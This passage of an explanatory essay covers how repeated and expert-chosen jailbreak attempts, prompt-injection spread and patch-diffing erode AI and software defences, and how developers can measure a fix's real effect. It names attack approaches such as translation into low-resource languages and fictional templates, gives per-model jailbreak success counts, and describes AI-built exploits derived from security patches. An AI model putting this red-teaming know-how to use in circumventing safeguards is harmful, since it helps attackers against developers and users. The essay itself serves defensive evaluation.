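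The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 answers. Some of the Llama 2 answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the true figure may be lower than half.

The formula also assumes that every request is equally easy to get through. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead lets p vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The chance that all n attempts fail then shrinks as a power of n, much more slowly than the formula's exponential decline, because most extra attempts go to requests that almost never succeed.

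If success rates follow one simple beta distribution with an average of 0.2%, the expected share of requests for which at least one of n attempts succeeds is n/(n + 499). With 1,000 attempts this is 67%, compared with 86% under the simple formula. If the fix halves the average success rate, 499 becomes 999 and the share falls to 50%, so most of the risk remains.

Adaptive attacks also appear to have diminishing returns. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that about half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in adaptive search came in the first of up to three rounds. In the prompt injection competition, however, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts for all 13 models. This may be partly because participants could reuse a strategy that worked, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates.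 The steady rise therefore does not mean that people kept finding new weaknesses.

What attackers choose to try can matter more than how often they try. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques and combined them into attacks, first at random and then with experts choosing the combinations. They counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time on at least one dangerous subject, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks.

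| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

When experts chose the techniques, attacks were about 12 times as likely to succeed against Grok as random attacks were, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found, but did so more successfully by dropping techniques that did nothing or made the attack worse. A defender who tested only random attacks would have found the right weak points but badly underestimated how easy they were to exploit.

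A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse and close the account of somebody who makes hundreds of suspicious requests, although the attacker may open another. The formula leaves out this defence. The developer of an open-weight model can't use it, because people run the model on their own computers and can make as many attempts as those computers allow.

### Patches that reveal the flaw

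When a person becomes immune, the virus learns nothing from it, whereas attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that automates part of the work of turning a patch into an exploit. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input. The system compares the old and new versions of a program, finds the added check, calculates an input that would fail it, and tries that input on the old version.

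One example is a program that adds 2 to an even number, or 3 to an odd one, and uses the result as the amount of memory to reserve. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a result above 4,294,967,295 wraps round to start again from zero. If the input is 4,294,967,294, the program adds 2, gets 0 and reserves far too little memory. Only three of the 4.3 billion possible inputs cause this fault, and random guessing would be unlikely to find them. The patch checks that the result is larger than the input. Anyone who reads the patch can find the three inputs by working out when that check fails.

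The system produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes. At the time, it took about a day for 80% of computers to check Windows Update for a new patch. The first people to receive a patch could therefore have attacked most other computers before the patch reached them.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that Brumley and colleagues had not generated working exploits. They counted as an exploit any input that made the program do something unsafe, even if it might only crash the program. Taking control of a computer requires many more steps, and their system automated one of them in certain cases.

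AI has since automated more of those steps. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with no internet access the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent triggered 56 of the flaws. Attempts, including failures, took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. The agent again only caused crashes, but security fixes often take dozens of days to get from the main version of Linux to the versions people use, which leaves an attacker plenty of time for the remaining work. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on a similar system, found that attackers commonly have only the patch to work from.

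In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. The model turned eight of them into working exploits that could run an attacker's code. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla had published these fixes in its source code a median of 19 days before it released the corrected browser, so attackers could study a fix before ordinary users could install it.

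The same model built eight exploits from 21 Windows patches without seeing the source code, for about $2,000 each. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model at least triggered 13 of those.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own model with the safeguards off. The Firefox exploits attacked the JavaScript engine by itself, not the whole browser. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even so, these exploits were much closer to complete attacks than the ones Errata Security had criticised.

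Real attacks have also followed disclosure quickly. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after the flaw became public, and one in another tool, Marimo, after less than ten hours. The attackers may not have started from the patches. Heldt and colleagues observed that a patch can sometimes help an attacker even against systems that have installed it.

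The time an attacker needs can decide whether an epidemic happens at all. Suppose half of the machines that are still vulnerable get the patch every ten days, and a worm would have an R₀ of 5 if nobody had it. If the attacker needs 30 days to turn the patch into a worm, one machine in eight is still vulnerable, R₀ is about 0.6 and the worm dies out. If the attacker needs one day, 93% are still vulnerable and R₀ is about 4.7. (This assumes that the worm picks its targets at random.)

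Patching is therefore worse than immunity for people who are slow to install the patch. Their neighbours' patches can still protect them from a worm, but the release of the patch may also have led attackers to write the worm. Vendors can shorten the dangerous period by releasing updates more often, as Mozilla has done by moving its smaller Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. They can also prevent whole classes of flaw, for example by rewriting important components in a programming language that rules out common memory errors.

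A hosted model largely avoids this problem because customers cannot compare the old and new weights, and the company can replace the old version everywhere. But describing the attack that led to a fix could still help people attack other companies' models. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of the competition's successful attacks, all against an open-weight Qwen model and none of which had worked on a closed model. They privately gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models.

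### How to measure the effect of a fix

Attackers can look for new weaknesses and use each other's discoveries, so a developer needs more than a single success rate to know what a fix has done. Three measurements would show its effect much more clearly.

The simplest method is to run the same attacks before and after the fix and compare the results case by case, as in the JEV comparison. Each attack needs several runs on both versions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed, although nothing had been fixed. If attacks work half of the time and a developer runs each one once on the new version, about half will seem to have stopped working even if the fix did nothing.

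The results also depend on how the tester combines the runs. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the stricter measure to find reliable attacks. The looser measure is more appropriate when an attacker needs only one success. Reporting the number of successes for each attack lets readers calculate both.

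Testers should also measure the share of harmful requests that succeed with at least one attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this share "union coverage" and recommends using it to decide what to patch first. Suppose two versions of an attack each work on 40 of 100 requests. If they work on the same 40, blocking one version protects none of them, because the other still works. If they work on entirely different requests, 80 are vulnerable at first, and blocking one version leaves 40.

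Old attacks can't reveal new weaknesses, so the developer also needs to search for new attacks, using the same budget each time. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations on Grok 4.3 and again on Grok 4.5. The number of experts' universal jailbreaks for biological weapons fell from ten to none. In each of the other four subjects, the number stayed about the same or rose, so a developer who measured only biological weapons would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

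The budget, the attacking model and the judge have to be the same for each version. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a method that kept rewriting the request beat a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points, but it was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the template only one. When the researchers allowed each up to five, and gave the rewriting method a single line of search instead of five, the template won by 50 points.

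Changing the judge had an even larger effect. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu seemed to succeed 96% of the time when a program searched the answers for words of refusal, but only 2.7% of the time when an AI model judged them. For one model, most of the answers the researchers checked were just the request translated back into English.

Failing to find a universal jailbreak within the budget doesn't prove that none exists. The 67 techniques can form over 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random ones are a representative sample and none is a universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of all combinations, or around 300,000, could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. These are often stronger, so a full test should include some.

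For attacks that spread between systems, the developer or operator also needs to measure the largest connected vulnerable part of the deployment network. They take an attack that still works, map the systems it works on and the open channels between them, and find the largest group that a single infection could reach. They need to repeat this for each important attack.

Suppose a firm has 100 AI assistants in ten equal teams, all running one model and sharing one document store. It can either add a filter that recognises known attacks or give each team a separate store. With invented figures, the three measurements might look like this:

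| Measurement | Before | With the filter | With separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks that still work, of 200 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| New attacks found in 10,000 attempts | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Most assistants that one infection can reach | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The filter does very well against the saved attacks, but an attacker willing to search has almost as many options as before, and one infection could still reach every assistant. The separate stores don't make an individual assistant harder to fool, so they show no benefit when tested only on the saved attacks, but they limit an outbreak to one team. If an attacker can send prompts to all 100 assistants directly, the connections don't matter, and the firm should count the vulnerable assistants instead.

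The firm would have to repeat the measurements as it added assistants and opened new channels, but it can at least list its own systems. Nobody can list all the copies of an open-weight model, because the developer has no central point from which to see how people use or modify them, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains. Developers can examine modified versions that people post publicly and look for signs of similar misuse on their own hosted models, but they cannot see private copies.
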